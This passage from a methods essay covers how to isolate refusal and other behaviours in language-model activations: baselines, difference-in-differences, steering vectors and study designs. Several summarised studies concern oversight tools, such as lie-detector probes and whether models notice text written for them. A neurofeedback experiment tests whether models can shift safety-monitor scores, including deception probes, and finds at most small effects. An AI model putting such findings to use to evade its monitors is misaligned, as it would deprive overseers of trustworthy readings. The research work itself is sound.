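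The regression can also estimate a separate correction for each moment. MNE's *Regression-based baseline correction*, a tutorial for a brain-recording software package, describes this as an advantage when the voltage drifts slowly, since the baseline may predict later moments less well. We could likewise fit a separate slope for each token position in a model's response, because the tenth token might retain more of the prompt's content than the three-hundredth.

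Higher classifier accuracy is not enough to justify such corrections. Kessler, Enge and Skeide (2024), in *How EEG preprocessing shapes decoding performance*, processed recordings from seven experiments in 2,592 ways and trained classifiers to tell the experimental conditions apart. Subtracting a baseline improved their neural network's accuracy. But removing eye movements from the recordings of one experiment lowered it, because participants tended to look towards the target and the classifier could use this. A probe that improves after subtraction may likewise have become better at detecting a confound.

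The baseline window also matters. In an experiment on mistakes, Kessler and colleagues took the baseline from before the stimulus rather than just before the participant's response, because brain activity just before the response can already differ between errors and correct responses. The same problem is a reason not to use the boundary token as a baseline.

### When does subtraction reduce noise?

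Even a subtraction that introduces no bias can make an estimate less precise. If readings vary equally in the two phases, with variance $\sigma^2$, and have correlation $r$ across the prompts within a group, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(g - e) = \sigma^2 + \sigma^2 - 2r\sigma^2 = 2(1-r)\,\sigma^2$$

This is smaller than $\sigma^2$ only if $r > 1/2$. Regression on the baseline leaves a variance of $(1-r^2)\,\sigma^2$, which is never larger than the original, apart from the error in estimating the slope:

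| Correlation between phases | No baseline | Subtraction | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.36 |

The values are multiples of $\sigma^2$. When the correlation is zero, subtraction doubles the variance, so the researcher needs twice as many prompts for the same precision. Regression is also the standard choice in randomised trials. *Does Exercise Improve Cognitive Performance?* reports a consensus among methodologists that regression has more statistical power than comparing changes.

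If the two variances differ, subtraction reduces noise when the slope of the generation reading on the encoding reading exceeds one half. This slope describes variation within a group, so it can differ from the carry-over in the one-half rule for bias, which describes what happens to the gap between groups. Subtraction can therefore reduce noise while adding bias, or reduce bias while adding noise.

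### Comparing ranks instead of averages

Parallel trends can hold for a reading and fail for its logarithm. Changes-in-changes, which Susan Athey and Guido Imbens introduced in 2006, avoids this by using the whole distribution of readings. Suppose the comparison prompts have encoding readings of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and their generation readings, in order of size, are 3, 4, 6 and 10. A behaviour prompt with an encoding reading of 3 matches the third-lowest comparison reading, so the method predicts that its generation reading would have been the third-lowest, 6, without the behaviour. Difference-in-differences would add the average increase of 3.25 and predict 6.25.

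Taking logarithms would not change the readings' ranks, so the choice of scale no longer matters. But the method assumes that one hidden quantity determines each untreated reading, that higher values always give higher readings, and that the quantity's distribution within each group is the same in both phases. The rule that turns this quantity into a reading can change between phases but must be the same for both groups. The encoding readings from the behaviour prompts must also lie within the range of those from the comparison prompts. A single hidden quantity is implausible when topic, length and difficulty all affect the reading and can change its rank.

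### Prompts, not tokens, are the sample

Fifty prompts with 200 response tokens each give 10,000 activations, but they are not 10,000 independent observations. Tokens from one prompt share its topic, wording and difficulty. If two tokens from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the overall average is

$$1 + (200 - 1) \times 0.1 = 20.9$$

times as large as for independent tokens. The 10,000 activations are then worth about 480 independent ones, and a standard error that ignores this is too small by a factor of 4.6. The simplest solution is to compute one within-prompt difference per prompt and treat those numbers as the data. If the model generates several responses to a prompt, the researcher should average them first.

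Sometimes even prompts are not independent. If 24 prompts come from eight sentence templates, it is safer to treat the templates as the independent units. Roth and colleagues discuss methods for such small numbers of groups, including one from Donald and Lang that uses a t-distribution with two fewer degrees of freedom than there are groups. With eight templates, an estimate has to be 2.45 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level, compared with 1.96 in a large sample. This method assumes that the errors shared within a template are normally distributed, with the same variance for every template.

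**Searching many components.** A model with 32 layers of 32 attention heads has 1,024 heads. If none of them were related to refusal, testing each at the 5% level would produce about 51 false positives. A permutation test can correct for this. The researcher shuffles the labels "behaviour" and "comparison" among the prompts, keeping each prompt's two readings together, and records the largest standardised difference-in-differences across all heads after each shuffle. After a thousand shuffles, a head's result under the original labels counts only if it exceeds 95% of these maxima. If the prompts come from templates, the shuffling must preserve the template grouping, as in Sion's test over families of related graphs.

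Kessler and colleagues used a related test that looks for runs of neighbouring time points. They warn that it does not establish exactly where a run begins or ends. If a researcher applied the test to layers, a significant run from layer 12 to layer 20 would not show that the behaviour starts at layer 12.

**Held-out prompts.** A direction always separates the prompts that produced it, even if they differ only by chance. Suppose activations have 4,096 dimensions, each with independent noise of variance 1, and there are 50 prompts in each group. The difference between the two averages has a variance of 1/50 + 1/50 = 0.04 in every dimension, so its typical length is

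$$\sqrt{4096 \times 0.04} = 12.8$$

If the researcher projects the same prompts onto this difference, the groups will appear to be about 12.8 standard deviations apart, even though the expected separation on new prompts is zero. The researcher should therefore choose the direction, layer, token window and comparison group on one set of prompts and report the result on another. Prompts from the same template belong in the same set, since otherwise the held-out prompts could share accidental features with those that produced the direction.

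## Is it better to compare two responses to the same prompt?

Comparing two responses to the same prompt removes every difference between prompts, including differences the researcher hasn't thought of, but the responses still differ in their text, which is a confound. For example, a model given the same request a hundred times may refuse sixty times and answer forty times, so a researcher can compare refusals with answers without changing the prompt.

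Holding the text constant as well would leave nothing to compare. Apart from rounding, a model's activations depend only on its weights and the text so far, so the same model with the same prompt and the same response has the same activations. Unless the researcher alters the activations directly, a comparison has to vary at least one of the three:

| Comparison | Prompt | Response text | Model |
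|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled responses to one prompt | Same | Different | Same |
| Forced responses to one prompt | Same | Different, but the researcher chooses how | Same |
| Opposed instructions, free responses | Different | Different | Same |
| Opposed instructions, one forced response | Different | Same | Same |
| One text, two models | Same | Same | Different |

### Letting chance decide

In the sampled design, the researcher samples many responses to one prompt, labels each as a refusal or an answer, and subtracts the average activation over the answers from the average over the refusals. Because the prompt is fixed, only random token sampling determines whether the model refuses, so the design resembles a randomised experiment.

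But the draws determine which words appear, and if one draw gives "I" instead of "Here", every later activation can reflect that word. The difference therefore measures the whole effect of taking one branch, including its length, wording and predictability. Because the two responses share all their activations until they diverge, the difference can't show what made the model likely to refuse, and subtracting the encoding baseline leaves it unchanged.

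The researcher has to subtract within each prompt before averaging over prompts. Suppose a reading is 10 in every response to prompt A and 0 in every response to prompt B, whether or not the model refuses. Out of ten responses to each prompt, the model refuses A nine times and B once. Pooling all the responses gives an average of 9 for refusals and 1 for answers. This difference of 8 comes entirely from the prompts, since the difference within each prompt is zero.

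In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how often the same prompt produces different outcomes. Four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered 876 harmful requests, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures (the setting that controls how random the sampling is). Another model labelled each response as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The label changed at least once for 18–28% of the requests, depending on the model tested, and for 13–24% at the highest temperature alone. Some of these changes are labelling errors. Even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most probable token, 5–12% of the labels changed, which Larsen attributes to rounding and to inconsistency in the labelling model.

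The requests that flip are also unusual. Among 112 requests for copyrighted text, 89% were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of 20 responses had the same label. None of the 15 requests about self-harm were unstable. A direction computed from sampled pairs could therefore mostly reflect how a model declines to reproduce copyrighted text such as song lyrics. Drawing more samples makes it possible to include requests that the model refuses more consistently. If a model answers a request 1% of the time, a hundred samples have a 63% chance of including at least one answer, though such a rare answer may be unusual in other ways.

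### Supplying the response

In the forced design, the researcher writes a refusal and an answer, attaches each to the same prompt and records the activations. This works for every prompt, including those the model always refuses. The researcher can also match the two texts in length and style, although they must still differ in some way.

**Contrastive activation addition**, introduced by Nina Rimsky and colleagues, compares two copies of a prompt that differ only in a single answer token. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard method. To study honesty, a researcher might ask "Is the sky often blue?", append "Yes" to one copy and "No" to the other, and record the activation at the answer token in each. The steering vector is the average difference between the paired activations over many questions.

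Braun and colleagues tested steering vectors made by averaging these differences on 36 datasets with Llama 2 7B. The vectors worked on average, but they made the desired answer less likely for about a third of the test questions (3% to 50%, depending on the dataset). Seven ways of building the prompt gave vectors with similar average effects but often very different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86 for the same questions. Sampling noise can't explain the different directions, because vectors from different random samples with the same type of prompt had a similarity above 0.99 once the samples were large enough. Steering worked better where the differences for individual questions pointed in similar directions, which a researcher can check before using an average.

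Even when two responses differ by only one token, the difference between them can reflect the token itself rather than the judgement it stands for, depending on the dataset. For example, the direction that Gao and colleagues built from lettered answers still pushed towards the original letters after the letters were reassigned. In all five reassignments, this push (3.00 to 4.13 on their scale) was larger than the push towards the intended meaning (−0.97 to 2.18). On another dataset, about whether actions are good or bad, the meaning had the larger effect.

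With longer responses, the tokens no longer line up. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, pair each activation from an unsafe response with the most similar one from a safe response before subtracting. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks vectors into a small number of components, on the differences. The overall unsafe-minus-safe direction included components related to rejecting requests, and removing those changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way. The pairing reduces differences in wording, but because it matches on activations, it favours pairs that differ least in the behaviour being studied, so the average difference may be too small.

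### Does the model notice forced text?

A forced response may also put the model in a state it would not reach by itself. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models recognise when someone else wrote text attributed to them. They used harmless choices, such as indie or blockbuster games, on which a model gave the same answer across seven phrasings. They then inserted text arguing for the other option into the model's reasoning, its answer or an earlier turn.

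When asked afterwards whether it had written the text, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly said it hadn't written 9–35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and it never denied writing its own text. It also often returned to its usual choice, doing so in 48.6% of cases when the inserted text was reasoning. In about half of these (25% of all cases), it didn't identify the insertion. Noticing an insertion and resisting it were nearly unrelated across models and conditions (correlation 0.08). An unfamiliar style mainly made models notice the insertion, while an uncharacteristic opinion mainly made them resist it.

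Models rarely mention forced text unprompted. When Wang, Mahajan and colleagues replaced a turn in an ordinary conversation and asked the model to continue, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever objected. So a smooth continuation is not evidence that forced text has left the model's state undisturbed.

These tests examined only what models wrote. Asvin G. and Lindsey intervened on the internal state of Llama-3.1-70B, which could report that someone had started its answer for it. They forced an answer about haggis after a request to think of any food, then replaced the saved keys and values of the user's tokens with those from a request to describe haggis. In four of five topics, the probability of reporting a forced opening fell from at least 0.56 to below 0.01. The replacement had the same effect even when made after the model had finished its answer. The model was apparently comparing the answer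 with an intention stored at the user's tokens.

A forced refusal after a harmless request would conflict with such an intention. Suppose refusal text adds $r$ to a reading and any conflict between text and intention adds $m$:

| | Forced refusal | Forced answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests the model would refuse | $r$ | $m$ | $r - m$ |
| Requests the model would answer | $r + m$ | 0 | $r + m$ |

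Averaging the two differences gives $r$, so using both kinds of request cancels the effect of the conflict if the conflict is equally strong in each. But suppose the model also performs some computation $c$ only when it refuses by its own choice. The top left cell becomes $r + c$, and the gap between the two rows becomes $c - 2m$, so the researcher can't distinguish $c$ from the absence of conflict.

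Measuring the "someone else wrote this" signal separately and subtracting it may not work. *Represented but misread* (2026) trained probes on newspaper passages to tell human from AI text. The probes did worse than chance on short chats because the direction separating the two had partly reversed.

The mismatch matters in practice for lie detectors. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, trained probes either on supplied truths and lies or on ones the model wrote itself, then tested both on both kinds of text:

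| Probe trained on | Tested on | Truthful responses wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied text | Supplied text | Fewest, for both model sizes |
| Supplied text | The model's own text | Most, and over half for the 8-billion-parameter model at strict settings |
| The model's own text | The model's own text | Few for the 70-billion-parameter model, except at the strictest settings |
| The model's own text | Supplied text | Nearly as many as the worst case for the 70-billion-parameter model |

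Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that supplied text did best because it was short and clean, so its better results don't show that it gives a truer picture of lying. The models' "own" lies also came from prompts that asked for lies. In practice, training and test text should come from the same source. For a study of refusal, the safest source is the model's own responses to the same prompt. Replaying them reproduces the original activations, apart from rounding, and neither response conflicts with what the model might have written.

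### Changing the instruction or the model

**Persona vectors** represent traits such as altruism or flattery. The comparison behind them varies both the instruction and the response. *Neural Transparency* (2025) used five pairs of system prompts, one encouraging a trait and the other discouraging it, and collected 400 responses to the same questions. Another model rated how strongly each response showed the trait, and only responses whose rating matched their prompt were kept. The vector is the average activation over response tokens under the encouraging prompts minus the average under the discouraging ones.

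Filtering the two sets of responses separately can leave them covering different questions. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) avoids this by keeping a question only if both of its responses pass. With either method, the instruction stays in the context while the model writes, so the vector may partly represent being told to show a trait.

The token window also varies between studies. *Persona Matters* (2026) computes the prompt average, the response average and the value at the last prompt token, but uses the response average in its experiments. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) uses both the first response token and the response average. Neither paper subtracts the prompt average from the response average.

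There is some evidence that persona vectors are robust. In *PERSONA* (2026), the vectors remained effective when different models wrote the opposed prompts. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted separate "evil" vectors from descriptions, dialogues and stories, and all three steered the model significantly. But a vector that contains several confounds along with the trait could also pass these steering tests.

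The **Activation Difference Lens** compares two models on the same text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues gave the same 10,000 unrelated texts to a model and to a version of it trained further on a narrow topic. They subtracted the original model's activations from the retrained model's at each of the first five tokens, averaged the differences and translated them into words. Position, wording and speaker cancel because both models see the same tokens.

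An AI agent with access to these differences identified the general subject of the extra training for 91% of 33 retrained models. Without them, it identified the subject for 39%, even after asking each pair of models 50 questions. But the signal came largely from overfitting, and the agents mostly failed when Minder and colleagues mixed an equal amount of ordinary text into the training. A similar comparison for refusal would need a version of the model that had learned not to refuse, and the difference would include everything else that this training had changed.

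The remaining option is to force the same response under different instructions. In *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026) told 25 models to copy a sentence while thinking about a concept such as bread, while not thinking about it, or with no instruction about the concept. They kept only trials in which the copy was accurate, so the response text was nearly constant. Models could generally strengthen the concept's signal when asked, and most could reduce it to about the level measured when they had no instruction about the concept.

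The baseline without an instruction shows how strong the signal is by default, but its prompt doesn't mention bread. "Think about bread" and "do not think about bread" both name the concept, so comparing them controls for that difference.

In a further experiment, Kowalski and colleagues also subtracted the average change along 29 other concept directions. If the instruction raises the bread reading by 5 and the other readings by an average of 2, the corrected effect is 3. This is a difference-in-differences with the other directions as the comparison group. The correction mattered when Gemma 3 27B had to factor polynomials while thinking about a concept, because readings along the other directions rose as the problems got harder. Part of any increase along the instructed direction was therefore not specific to the concept. The corrected effect stayed positive but declined slightly, and for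 the hardest problems it was no longer clearly above zero.

### A difference-in-differences on activations

The study closest to difference-in-differences on activations is *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026). In neurofeedback, people watch a measurement of their own brain activity and learn to change it. Baldelli and colleagues adapted this method to language models. In each turn of a conversation, the model produces a sentence, and the researchers compute a score from its activations on that sentence and report it in the next user message. They instruct the model either to maximise or to minimise the score.

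In the cleanest version, the sentence is the same in every turn and the researchers supply it, so the model can change its score only by processing the same words differently. Scores also change as the conversation gets longer, whatever the model does. Each real session therefore has control sessions with the same instructions and the same sentence, in which the reported scores are random numbers from 0 to 100. For objective $o$ at turn $t$, the effect is

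$$\tau_t^{o} = \bar y_t^{\,\text{real},\,o} - \bar y_t^{\,\text{control},\,o}$$

where $\bar y$ is the average score that the activations actually give. At turn 1 the effect is exactly zero. No score has appeared yet, so real and control sessions contain the same text and have the same activations. The groups have no starting gap, and carry-over, which causes so much trouble when refused and answered prompts differ from the outset, can't bias the comparison.

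Real and random scores differ in another way, because real scores change smoothly from turn to turn and random ones jump about. This alone might affect the activations. Baldelli and colleagues therefore take a second difference, $\tau_t^{\max} - \tau_t^{\min}$. Some invented scores show how it works:

| Objective | Real feedback | Random feedback | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise | 58 | 55 | 3 |
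| Minimise | 56 | 54 | 2 |

The score rose even when the model was supposed to lower it, so the rise in the maximising session is not enough to show control. Only the difference of 1 depends on the objective. The control sessions also remove the direct effect of the word "maximise" or "minimise" at every turn. Subtracting the first turn would remove that effect only if it stayed constant.

The experiment used ten models, 40 sentences and 42 different scores, on a scale where nearly all ordinary sentences fall within a 100-point range. After 30 turns, three models had a clearly positive second difference: Qwen3.5-27B (1.8 points), Qwen3.6-27B (1.1) and Gemma-4-31B (0.4). For the other seven, it was within 0.2 points of zero.

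The effects looked far larger when models could write their own sentences. By turn 20, Gemma-4-31B had moved its own score by 24 points and Qwen3.5-27B by 11. The researchers tested whether this required access to their own activations by letting other models write the sentences while still computing the score from the first model's activations. After adjusting for how skilled each writer was and how easily each model's scores moved, they found no advantage for models working on themselves. Much of the apparent control therefore came from learning which sentences scored well, which is another form of the response-text confound.

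Two further experiments used scores from safety monitors, which are probes for properties such as deception. With a fixed sentence, only Qwen3.5-27B showed a positive second difference. It was about one point and came from raising the monitor's score. On average over the six monitors, no model learned to lower the score. When models could reason before the sentence, the estimates became much noisier and no positive effect lasted.

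The monitors' scores drifted by tens of points over a session, under both real and random feedback. Comparing only the first and last turns, as a within-prompt difference compares prompt and response, would have shown an effect many times larger than the real one. The design still assumes, as Baldelli and colleagues acknowledge, that random scores affect the activations in the same way under both objectives. The experimenter also assigns the task in this design, whereas the model determines whether a refusal occurs.

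### A complete design for refusal

Same-prompt responses could be used to check a within-prompt difference, though nobody seems to have done this. When a model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers it, the activations from the answers approximate what the activations would have been without the refusal, which researchers using difference-in-differences normally have to infer. The same-prompt estimate can therefore serve as a benchmark, as the randomised experiment did for the job-training programme.

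The experiment would use 2,000 requests from a dozen categories, ranging from borderline to clearly harmful, with 50 responses to each sampled at temperature 1. Two judges would label every response, and partial refusals and responses they disagree on would be dropped. A prompt counts as "mixed" if at least five refusals and five full answers remain. Each category gets equal weight, so that copyright requests don't dominate. Half of the mixed prompts are for choosing the layer and direction, and the other half are for the results. Paraphrases of a request go in the same half.

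A good comparison group consists of harmless requests that the model always answers and that are similar to the harmful requests in subject, length and format. For example, a question about how a poison affects the liver could be paired with a request to make the poison.

The baseline should be an average over the user's request, excluding the first token of the sequence and the template tokens that follow the request. Dividing the response into tokens 1–10, 11–50 and 51–150 separates the opening, which will contain most of the stock wording, from the later text. The results should include how many responses reach each window.

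The following estimates should all use the same held-out prompts and the same direction. In the invented results, refusals of mixed prompts have an average reading of 3 in the prompt and 7 in the response. The corresponding averages for the comparison prompts are 1 and 3.5. Answers to the mixed prompts average 4.5.

| Estimate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Within-prompt difference | 7 − 3 | 4.0 |
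| Between-prompt difference | 7 − 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Difference-in-differences | (7 − 3) − (3.5 − 1) | 1.5 |
| Regression on the baseline, with a slope of 0.6 | 3.5 − 0.6 × 2 | 2.3 |
| Same-prompt difference | 7 − 4.5 | 2.5 |

The last row requires no assumption about carry-over and also lets us measure it. Mixed prompts exceed comparison prompts by 2 in the encoding phase and, when the model answers both, by 4.5 − 3.5 = 1 in the response, so the carry-over is 1/2 = 0.5. Here, difference-in-differences is too low by 1, the between-prompt difference is too high by 1, and regression is closest.

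This benchmark applies to mixed prompts, and the carry-over might differ for requests that the model always refuses. One check is to compare the carry-over for prompts refused about 10%, 50% and 90% of the time. If it barely changes, applying the benchmark to requests that are always refused is more reasonable. Confidence intervals should come from resampling whole prompts, or whole templates where prompts share one.

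**Controls.** Shuffling the "refusal" and "answer" labels among the responses to each prompt should reduce the same-prompt difference to about zero. Replies to requests about a missing file test whether the direction responds to any short, formulaic reply. Forcing the same neutral sentence after refused and answered requests shows whether the reading differs even when the response text is the same, although topic could still cause a difference. The patching test shows whether the direction affects refusals. Its controls should include the difference between two activations from random positions in ordinary chats. Minder and colleagues preferred this to a random vector, which may lie in directions that the model hardly uses.

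The researcher should decide in advance how large a difference matters. These results would then count against the claim that the subtraction isolates refusal:

- The difference-in-differences is further from the same-prompt estimate than the between-prompt difference is. Subtracting the baseline has then made the estimate worse.
- The within-prompt difference is about as large for answers to mixed prompts as for refusals, so it mostly measures the change from prompt to response.
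- The same-prompt difference is large in the first ten tokens and absent later, even in refusals that continue with an explanation. The direction then probably represents stock wording.
- Replies about missing files give a similar result, so the direction is not specific to refusal.
- Patching the direction changes the refusal rate no more than the control directions do, even though patching the whole activation changes it a lot.
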